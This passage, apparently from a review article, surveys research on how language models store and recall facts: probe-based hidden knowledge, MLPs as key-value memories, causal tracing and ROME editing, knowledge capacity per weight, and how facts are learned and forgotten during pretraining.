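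$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

The score can be external, using only the probabilities of output tokens, or internal, using the activations as well. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external one. These are Gemma's scores for the Volvo B58:

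| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer scores higher in three of these pairs when answers are scored by the probability of writing them (K = 0.375), in five when they are scored by P(True) (K = 0.625), and in all eight when they are scored by the probe (K = 1).

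The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had a language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best external score, which was always P(True). The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

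Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have been 32.0 percent. The models' failure to produce the correct answer therefore lowered accuracy by more than the probe raised it.

"Knowledge" here requires less than belief. The probe ranked the right answer, "Volvo Buses", first but gave it only 0.465, which means it was rated slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A model could therefore get a perfect K without believing any of the answers.

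The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on labelled answers to other questions of the same four kinds, while the external scores had no such training. The probe may have learned, for example, what a typical manufacturer's name looks like. The definition requires a comparison with every possible external score, but the study tried only three, so a better way of asking might narrow the gap. The study also used only one wording per question, although the definition averages over all possible wordings.

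Calderon and colleagues found evidence, from answers alone and without a probe, that models store facts they fail to retrieve. Thinking helped the models recall many of those facts, so models can access at least some of their hidden knowledge themselves.

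## Where in the network is a fact stored?

If a model can recall a fact that isn't in its context, its weights must hold that fact in some form. To find out where, researchers follow the activations while the model recalls the fact, or change some of the weights and see whether the model's answer changes. The two methods often give different locations.

### MLPs as memories

About two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer's layers are in the MLPs. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each MLP works as a memory made of pairs of keys and values (unrelated to the keys and values in attention). If we leave out the constants, the MLP formula becomes a sum over these pairs:

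$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one position, $k_i$ is a row of the first weight matrix and $v_i$ is a column of the second. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large if the activations match the key $k_i$, and σ sets negative products to zero. If the products for three keys are 2, −1 and 0.5, the MLP adds $2v_1 + 0.5v_3$ to the residual stream.

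To see what the keys match, the team sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 passages that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the passages. A key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer matched passages about television shows.

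The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a value made most likely was the actual next word of its key's best-matching passage in up to 3.5 percent of cases. That is far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance, but most values still did not match, and in the lower ten layers almost none did. An MLP also combines many values rather than looking up a single row in a table of facts. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any individual value.

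A fact may instead depend on a combination of keys. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case in which the activations for "Michael" and "Jordan" combine into a direction that represents the basketball player. That direction retrieves "plays basketball". The weights still store the association, but as a link between two directions in the activations, each of which can involve many keys.

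### From the subject to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two older models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and "Apple" is the answer. For each model, they took about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly and blocked parts of the computation to see what the answer depended on.

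Recall begins at the last token of the subject, where the early MLPs add information about it. In one study, researchers applied the model's final output step to the activations there and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost half. Switching off early MLPs in GPT-2 XL lowered the share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30 percent.

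Next, information about the relation reaches the last position in the sentence, where the model predicts the answer. Blocking attention from that position to the words outside the subject reduced the answer's probability by 35 to 45 percent.

In later layers, attention heads at the last position extract the answer from the activations at the subject. Blocking their access to the subject reduced the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. In 68 percent of the sentences, the final answer was the top-ranked token in the update from at least one of GPT-2 XL's attention layers. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the activations at the subject, so the heads were selecting it from many associations.

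This is close to what Merullo and colleagues found for capital cities in GPT-2 Medium. Besides moving information, a head can directly link a token of the subject to the answer through its weights. This happened in 30 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39 percent in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL these links were spread over 150 heads, and the heads involved most often held hundreds of them, so one head serves many facts. A fact can also depend on both early MLPs and later heads.

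### Causal tracing

Blocking a component shows whether the answer depends on it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which tests whether a single activation is enough to restore a lost answer. The method requires three runs of the model.

In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all its activations. Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.80. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability falls to 0.05. The third run uses the same noise, but at one position and one layer the researchers put back the activations they saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.45,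 the indirect effect of those activations is

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}} = 0.45 - 0.05 = 0.40$$

Repeating the third run for every position and layer produces a map of where restoration helps. (The probabilities in this example are invented.)

For 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring activations just before the answer also had a large effect, as expected, but attention mattered more there.

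Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts when the model processes the last token of the subject. They also suggested that any of these layers could store any given fact. But causal tracing only shows which activations matter, so they tested the claim about storage by changing the weights.

### Rewriting a fact

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes the second weight matrix of one MLP. It treats this matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key into a value. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME first needs the key for "Space Needle". It finds this by averaging the activations inside the MLP at the subject's last token over a set of short random texts that end in the name. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it, with a penalty for changing how the model continues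 "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key k* produces the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

C describes which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it reduces the effect on other memories. If we ignore C, a small example shows how the edit works. Let the key for the Space Needle be (1, 0) with the value (3, 0) for Seattle, and the key for the Eiffel Tower (0, 1) with the value (0, 2) for Paris. To give the Space Needle the value (0, 2), ROME adds the difference between the new and old values, (−3, 2), to the first column:

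$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix sends both keys to (0, 2). The change has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single list, here (−3, 2). The Eiffel Tower keeps its old value because its key is perpendicular to the Space Needle's. A landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) would receive 60 percent of the change, so edits can also affect similar subjects.

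Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The first two columns below show how often the edited model assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one, in the original wording and in paraphrases. The last column shows how often it still assigned a higher probability to the true answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect. All figures are percentages.

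| | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with small changes only | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on every measure. After it changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but the edit did not change the field the model gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, the same location that causal tracing had identified on average.

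But an edit works in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it outputs for Seattle. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) finds that ROME did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms than on the edited sentence, and argues that the method alters fragile associations between words rather than factual knowledge. A rank-one change can also slightly alter nearly all of the roughly 10 million entries in the edited GPT-2 XL matrix, so the edit doesn't identify a few weights that held the old fact.

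### Tracing doesn't predict where edits work

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers it identifies for that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. The researchers edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer.

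The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in ROME's success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13).

ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this can't account for the whole result. Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT, two forms of fine-tuning, and other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variation on average, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most in an artificial task where the edited model had to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, as in causal tracing itself.

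A possible explanation is that one layer can outweigh what the others add to the residual stream. Suppose that five layers each add 2 points to the score of "Seattle". An edit at a sixth layer that adds 15 points to "Paris" will change the answer, even if that layer previously contributed nothing. ROME searches for a value that has this effect, so its success shows that the edited layer can supply the new answer, but not that it stored the old one. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

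They still see some value in tracing because it revealed the importance of the subject's last token, which is also the best position for ROME edits on average. In their view, tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Many earlier studies had edited a component to confirm that it was the right one, and this now looks like weak evidence. Engineers still use average tracing results to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), a paper on a newer editing method, does this for six models but adds that the chosen weights don't store facts in isolation.

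Tracing results can also depend on the wording. When *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower, the effect peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and at layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few examples, but if the fact were stored in one fixed layer, rewording the prompt should not shift the peak by eight layers.

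Restoring an activation can help either because the activation contains the answer or because it only determines which fact later layers retrieve. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, call these content and routing. They compared the activations of Qwen2.5-3B for questions about the continents of two countries, such as Kenya and China, and removed the part that represented the continent. The remaining direction marked which country the question was about. Reversing it changed both the answer and the continent represented in later layers, although the edit had left the continent part untouched. In a related test, later layers depended less on one kind of routing but still depended on content. The pattern was less clear in Gemma, and Llama showed no sustained effect of routing, so this sequence may not hold for all models.

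### One fact, several paths

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that have to process a subject before the model can give the right answer. In one example, the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" should produce "German". Layer 9 was the earliest layer after which the activations at "Angela Merkel" needed no further processing. The researchers then tried to skip earlier layers by replacing their activations with those from the same sentence about Bill Gates. Jumping from the embeddings to layer 5 made the model answer "English", which means the skip removed necessary processing. Jumping to layer 4 still gave "German", and from there the model could jump to layer 8.

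Hochman and colleagues found that, for most facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, several layers were necessary but often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one longer alternative path through deeper layers. Models don't necessarily use these alternatives in a normal run, but their existence helps explain why removing a component may do little damage. The researchers suggest that an edit works if it changes a necessary step in processing the subject, whether or not the fact is stored there.

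The components involved also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In the GPT and Llama models, early MLPs had the largest effects, as in the original study. In Qwen and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention had larger effects than early MLPs. Two follow-up tests of this difference gave conflicting results. Cutting off the attention layers barely reduced the effect, which did not confirm the finding, but removing their output completely did support it. Early attention also joins the tokens of a name together, so these layers may help the model recognise the subject without storing facts about it.

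The original pattern extends beyond ordinary chatbots. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found early MLP effects and late attention effects in all four models it traced, including models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. General rules seem to be more scattered than single facts. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and traced a rule's formula and verbal description to earlier layers than its application to particular cases.

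The best evidence for larger commercial models comes from circuit tracing, which Lindsey and colleagues used to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The method replaces the MLPs with an approximation that is easier to interpret. It describes a path through the activations, but doesn't show which of the model's original weights link Dallas to Texas.

### How much fits into the weights?

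Researchers can measure how much information a model stores without knowing where it is stored. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, so a model could not guess these details from general knowledge.

If a person is equally likely to have been born in any of 200 cities, their birth city contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. A model that always gives the right city has stored all of these bits, and one that gives it a probability of one half has stored about 6.6. A whole biography contains 47.6 bits. With ten million people, each name adds about 4 more, for a total of roughly 516 million bits across all the biographies. A model's capacity ratio is the number of bits it has learned divided by its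 number of weights.

When the training text presented each fact 1,000 times, the ratio peaked at about 2 bits per weight for models with between 1 million and 500 million weights, and never exceeded 2.3. The ten million biographies would therefore need around 260 million weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the same ratio gives

$$7 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 14 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 1.75 \text{ gigabytes}$$

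At 16 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, eight times the 14 billion bits of knowledge it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Reducing the precision of each weight from 16 to 8 bits after training had almost no effect on how much knowledge a model could store, but reducing it to 4 bits cut that amount by more than half.

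Real models probably store much less. When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight. When seven eighths of the training text was also useless, capacity fell another 20-fold, although marking the useful passages with a special token cut that loss to twofold. Web text repeats most facts much less evenly than these biographies did.

In the experiment, models without any MLPs reached the same 2 bits per weight after 1,000 presentations of each fact, so attention weights can store facts too. After 100 presentations, removing the MLPs lowered capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. MLPs may therefore matter partly because they help a model learn facts faster.

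Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens and obtained a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token, so it contained 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions allow a sequence to be compressed to 200 bits, the model has memorised the other 504. As the researchers added more sequences, the total number of bits memorised rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 complete sequences.

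The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit of the training text that the model retains, and their random sequences contain nothing else to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and personal details, although their models also use weights to learn English sentences. After fine-tuning, their models could also answer questions about these details, which requires more than reproducing a text. Training also differed. Morris and colleagues' models processed about two billion sequences in total, so they processed each sequence in a set of 100,000 about 20,000 times. The models they used to measure capacity had at most 20 million weights, so applying 3.6 bits per weight to a model with 7 billion weights would be a large extrapolation.

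Neither figure holds for every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test on small transformers that had to memorise random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) nevertheless treats the two earlier figures as a range of 2 to 4 bits, and uses factual capacity to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. It also cites a 2024 estimate that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. That estimate is hard to compare with Allen-Zhu and Li's claim about Wikipedia because both the facts and the training differ.

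Which facts a model stores also depends on how often they appear in its training text. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 38 models on scholarly references and found that recall improved with both the number of weights and the amount of training text on the topic. A formula using these two factors explained about 60 percent of the variation in recall among the 16 models used to fit it. Larger models improved mainly on topics that appeared too rarely in training for smaller models to learn.

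## How does a model acquire a fact during training?

A model's training text may mention the capital of France thousands of times, so it is hard to tell what any one mention contributed. Researchers therefore invent facts, insert them into the training text at known points, and measure the probability the model assigns to the right answer at successive checkpoints. If that probability jumps right after an insertion, the inserted text is almost certainly the cause.

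Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon, into the pretraining text of OLMo, an open model. OLMo's developers had published checkpoints and the training text in its original order, so the team could resume pretraining from a checkpoint and change only a small part of the text. They inserted 40 passages ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart, another 40 ten times in different wordings, and the remaining 40 only once. Throughout, they tested the model on 1,800 unfinished sentences. Some came word for word from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several sentences.

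### A jump after each exposure

In the version of OLMo with 7 billion weights, the probability of the right endings rose within a few steps of each exposure to a passage, then fell until the next one. It didn't fall all the way back, so on average the gains accumulated. The probability rose most for sentences copied from the passages, less for paraphrases, and least for sentences that combined several facts.

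The model with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure than one with a billion. But a checkpoint that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on 170 billion. Longer pretraining therefore doesn't seem to make a model better at picking up facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining helps because the model encounters more facts, more often.

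To describe the forgetting, they measured R, the share of the total gain that was left t steps after the last peak. It fell roughly in line with the logarithm of time:

$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

At the checkpoint after 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 for sentences copied from passages the model had seen in identical form. The model therefore lost about a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000, which means that forgetting is quick at first and then slows down.

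Identical repeats produced bigger jumps than reworded ones, even when the test sentences were themselves paraphrases. But the model usually forgot the identical passages faster (0.25, against 0.21 for reworded ones), and about 1,000 steps after the last exposure the two groups had reached a similar level. One exception was at the latest checkpoint, where forgetting on sentences that combined several facts was slightly faster after reworded passages (0.19) than after identical ones (0.16).

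### Why a rare fact may never settle

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what such gains and losses imply. Suppose each exposure adds g to the logarithm of the right answer's probability, and a share r of the accumulated gain survives until the next exposure. After n exposures the gain is

$$G_n = g\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

which can never exceed g/(1 − r). Let g be 1, so that each exposure multiplies the probability by about 2.7, and let the right answer start at 0.001 percent. If the text mentions a fact often, perhaps 90 percent of the gain survives from one mention to the next. If it mentions the fact rarely, perhaps only 20 percent does. These are the probabilities just after an exposure:

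| Exposures | Frequent fact (r = 0.9) | Rare fact (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.007% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| 50 | 21% | 0.003% |

A fact that appears often in the training data becomes much more likely to be the model's answer, while a rare fact gains almost no probability after its second exposure, however long training continues.

Chang and colleagues extended their forgetting curves to estimate when none of the gain would be left. At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the gain on sentences copied from identical passages would disappear after about 100 billion more tokens. They propose a "learnability threshold", an interval between mentions beyond which a model can't learn a fact at all. But they tracked the forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens, so 100 billion is a long extrapolation. The estimate also depends heavily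 on how the model is trained. It fell to about 3 billion tokens when they updated the weights after every 128 sequences of text instead of every 2,048. They also measured only probabilities and didn't check when the model would start to give the right answer.

Larger models learn more each time they see a fact, so they should be able to learn rarer facts. This fits the finding in *Predictable Confabulations* that larger models improve mainly on topics that are rare in the training text.

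### The plateau before recall

OLMo could already recall many facts when these experiments began. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to see how recall develops. Most of the models had 44 million weights, and all of them trained only on biographies of invented people, a design adapted from Allen-Zhu and Li. A program assembled each new biography from a stock of sentence patterns. It reserved some of each person's patterns for testing, so a model couldn't succeed by reproducing a text from training.

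In a short initial phase, the models learned general statistics, such as which universities are common. If 200 universities are equally common, a model at this stage gives each a probability of about 0.5 percent, whoever the sentence is about. Performance then plateaued at exactly the level of an ideal model that had no information about any individual. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the training text. The models began to link people to their own universities and employers only after the plateau. At the same time, they began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training text.

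Models trained on ordinary text begin with general statistics too. As Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*, Tyler Chang and co-authors compared models of about 124 million weights with simple tables of word sequences. The models' predictions first resembled the overall frequency of each token, then came closest to the frequencies of two-token sequences, then of three, four and five.

The network keeps changing during the plateau, although its accuracy hardly does. To learn where someone studied, the model has to adjust the weights that process the person's name. But the error occurs later in the sentence, when the model predicts the university, and attention determines which earlier tokens that error affects. If attention is spread over words such as "received their education in", most of the correction affects how the model processes those words instead of the name. Zucchet and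 colleagues therefore suspected that learning stalls until the model attends to the name when predicting the university.

They tested this by saving one model's attention patterns at various checkpoints and imposing them on a new model from the start of its training. Patterns from later in the plateau generally made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than untrained ones, apparently because the model then attended more to the words that indicate the type of answer than to the name. These results are strong evidence that attention limits how fast these models learn facts. The evidence that attention to the name is specifically responsible is weaker, since the team only observed that it rose during the plateau. Recurrent models without attention also had a plateau, so other ways of moving information between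 tokens may cause the same delay.

The plateau became shorter when some people appeared more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues made the frequency of the person ranked i proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, and the plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. With α at 0.7, the most frequent person appears about 25 times as often as the hundredth. The models could form their recall circuits on the frequent people and then use those circuits for everyone. But afterwards they learned about the rare people more slowly, because they saw them less often. The best results came from training on a small group first and then on everyone equally.

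Chang and colleagues would probably have missed such a plateau, since their earliest checkpoints came after about 170 billion tokens of training. But they noticed that the smaller OLMo gained and lost facts erratically at its earliest checkpoint, and they suggest that a model may need a certain amount of pretraining before it can acquire facts steadily.

### Memorised but out of reach

Zucchet and colleagues varied the wording of their biographies because of an earlier experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model that has memorised a text can also answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million weights on 100,000 biographies, one per person, each giving six facts in the same order. After 540 passes through the text, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as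 "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and asked it the same questions about the other half.

The model answered 9.7 percent of the questions correctly, and more than half of those answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. A model with 682 million weights and 1,350 training passes did no better overall. But when each person had five biographies, with different wording and the sentences in random order, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent. Rewording without reordering gave 41 percent, and repeating the same six sentences in five different orders gave 70 percent.

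A probe on the activations showed why. When each person had a single biography, the probe could predict the employer from the activations just after the person's name in only about 2 percent of cases, against nearly 100 percent just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university, and a question supplies none of that. With varied biographies, the probe could predict the employer almost every time from the activations just after the person's name.

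Fine-tuning came too late to fix this. Mixing questions about half of the people into the pretraining text worked better, raising accuracy on the other half to 86.6 percent even when each person had only one biography. The model also answered questions about people with one biography more accurately when some of the other people had several.

Calderon and colleagues found that even GPT-5 fails to retrieve many facts it has stored. This could be partly because the training text mentions those facts in only one way, though nobody has shown this for models of that size.

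Varied wording also helps other small models. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained models on a similar set of biographies and tested whether they could complete new wordings of the facts. Pythia-160M got the first token of the answer right 15 percent of the time with one biography per person and 95 percent with five. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 14 and 95 percent. On the training texts themselves, both models scored about 95 percent whether they had one biography per person or five. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results for models with a billion weights trained on biographies of 20 million invented people, and say that another team confirmed the effect in Llama 7B, which had been pretrained on real text.

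### Paraphrases or explanations?

Unlike a birth date, which can only be reworded, a scientific argument can also be explained in a blog post or worked through in a textbook. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, call such texts auxiliary views and compared them with paraphrases. They took 36 recent documents that were not in OLMo 2's training data: computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. GPT-5-mini rewrote each document as a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of questions and answers, and GPT-4.1 wrote the paraphrases.

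In the version closest to real pretraining, the team resumed training a 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps and inserted the material at every step. Every condition had the same number of tokens about the documents. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model then answered correctly. A document stated the answer to each factual question, while inference questions required the model to combine statements.

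| Training material | Factual | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Original documents | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

Some of the improvement on inference questions may have come from GPT-5-mini, which could have added explanations that the documents lack. The factual result is more surprising, because the answers were phrases from the originals and appeared less often in the auxiliary views. But the model that saw only auxiliary views was worse than every other trained version at completing a sentence with the exact phrase. After 100 exposures, the best score on factual questions was only eight percentage points above the starting level.

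These results come from real documents and from larger models than most work on the subject uses. The benefit was small or absent in models with a billion weights, appeared at 7 billion and increased with size up to 32 billion, the largest tested. In five other models with 7 to 12 billion weights, adding auxiliary views to paraphrases raised factual scores by 1.2 to 3.3 points. Text written by people gave a similar pattern, but this test covered only two documents.

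Paraphrases made a huge difference for Allen-Zhu and Li but little for Chang and colleagues. Lee and colleagues also suggest that this is because of batch size, the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights. At a batch size of 64, a model with 7 billion weights improved for about 20 exposures to the same document and then became sharply worse, while paraphrases let it improve for about 40. Larger batches included more unrelated text in each update, which also prevented this collapse, and the advantage of paraphrases largely disappeared. Allen-Zhu and Li used a batch size of 96, and Chang and colleagues used 2,048.

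This can't be the full explanation. Paraphrasing slightly harmed Lee and colleagues' model, which had a billion weights, but it helped Allen-Zhu and Li's model enormously, and that model was about an eighth of the size. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained their model from scratch, with no other text from which it could learn that facts belong to names. A pretrained model has already been trained on text about many people in many wordings, so it may depend less on having several versions of each new fact.

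### Predicting when a model will learn a fact

If acquisition depends on the training text, we should be able to predict when a model will learn a given fact. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tried to do this for three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million weights. For each fact, he measured how strongly short word sequences in the training text favoured the right answer over a particular wrong one. He counted the fact as acquired at the training step after which the model's preference for the right answer stayed above a threshold.

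A formula fitted to other facts predicted these times, but was typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. If it predicted step 8,000, the model might well acquire the fact at step 4,500 or 14,000. That is too imprecise for planning a training run, but better than assuming that all facts take equally long. When the models with 70 and 160 million weights predicted text equally well, the numbers of facts they had acquired typically differed by only about 2 out of 300.

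Picozzi also tested whether the kind of evidence affects how long a fact takes to learn. Sometimes the last word before the answer is enough to favour the right answer, and sometimes a combination of several words is needed. In an artificial language, he randomly assigned otherwise identical facts to the two kinds of evidence. Among the facts that the model learned earliest, those that required the longer context took about 4.3 times as many training steps. In another experiment, with three types of transformer and two other artificial languages, they took 1.75 to 2.86 times as many. Since the assignment was random, the kind of evidence must have caused the delay. Two facts that appear equally often may therefore take very different times to learn.

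There is some evidence that larger models learn tasks in a regular order, but it doesn't cover single facts. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine models with 410 million to 13 billion weights through up to a trillion tokens of pretraining, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each of 91 simple tasks. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Models learned copying first, then simple world knowledge such as naming capitals, then arithmetic with several steps. The order was no longer consistent when the team instead recorded when each model reached a certain fraction of its own best score.

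What a model already partly knows also affects how fast it learns. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 real pairs of a medical term and its code, such as "ataxia" and HP:0001251. Before training, the model gave the right code for 2.8 percent of the terms. For some others, it gave the right code at least once in 50 randomly sampled answers, which they call latent knowledge. A lucky guess is unlikely because the codes have seven digits.

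After 20 passes through the training examples, the model had learned 71.9 percent of the pairs. It needed an average of 2.9 passes for pairs with latent knowledge and 11.4 for the rest. After the researchers accounted for how often the terms and codes appeared in the medical literature, the model was still about 2.6 times as likely at any given point to learn a pair with latent knowledge as one without it, averaged over the training period. But the reported averages imply that fewer than one pair in ten had latent knowledge, and latent knowledge can't explain why the model learned some of the remaining pairs much sooner than others.

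Part of what looks like learning during fine-tuning may therefore be easier access to information already in the weights. A related experiment with codes from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological processes, molecular functions and parts of cells, also suggests this. After training on 400 pairs of terms and codes, the model gave the right code for 5.8 percent of the terms it had not trained on and had previously got wrong. The codes are largely arbitrary, so the model could hardly have worked them out, and the improvement was more common for terms where it had latent knowledge of the code.

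### Facts that disappear again

Picozzi's definition of acquisition requires the model's preference to last, but it often doesn't. *LensLapse* (2026), a tool by Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, shows a model's predictions at successive checkpoints. When Pythia-70M completed "The capital of Japan is the city of", "Tokyo" became the most probable next token at step 8,000 but lost that position for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000. It ranked first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints, and its probability at the end of training was 8 percent. In the corresponding sentence about France, "Paris" ranked first only in the model with 160 million weights, and its probability later declined.

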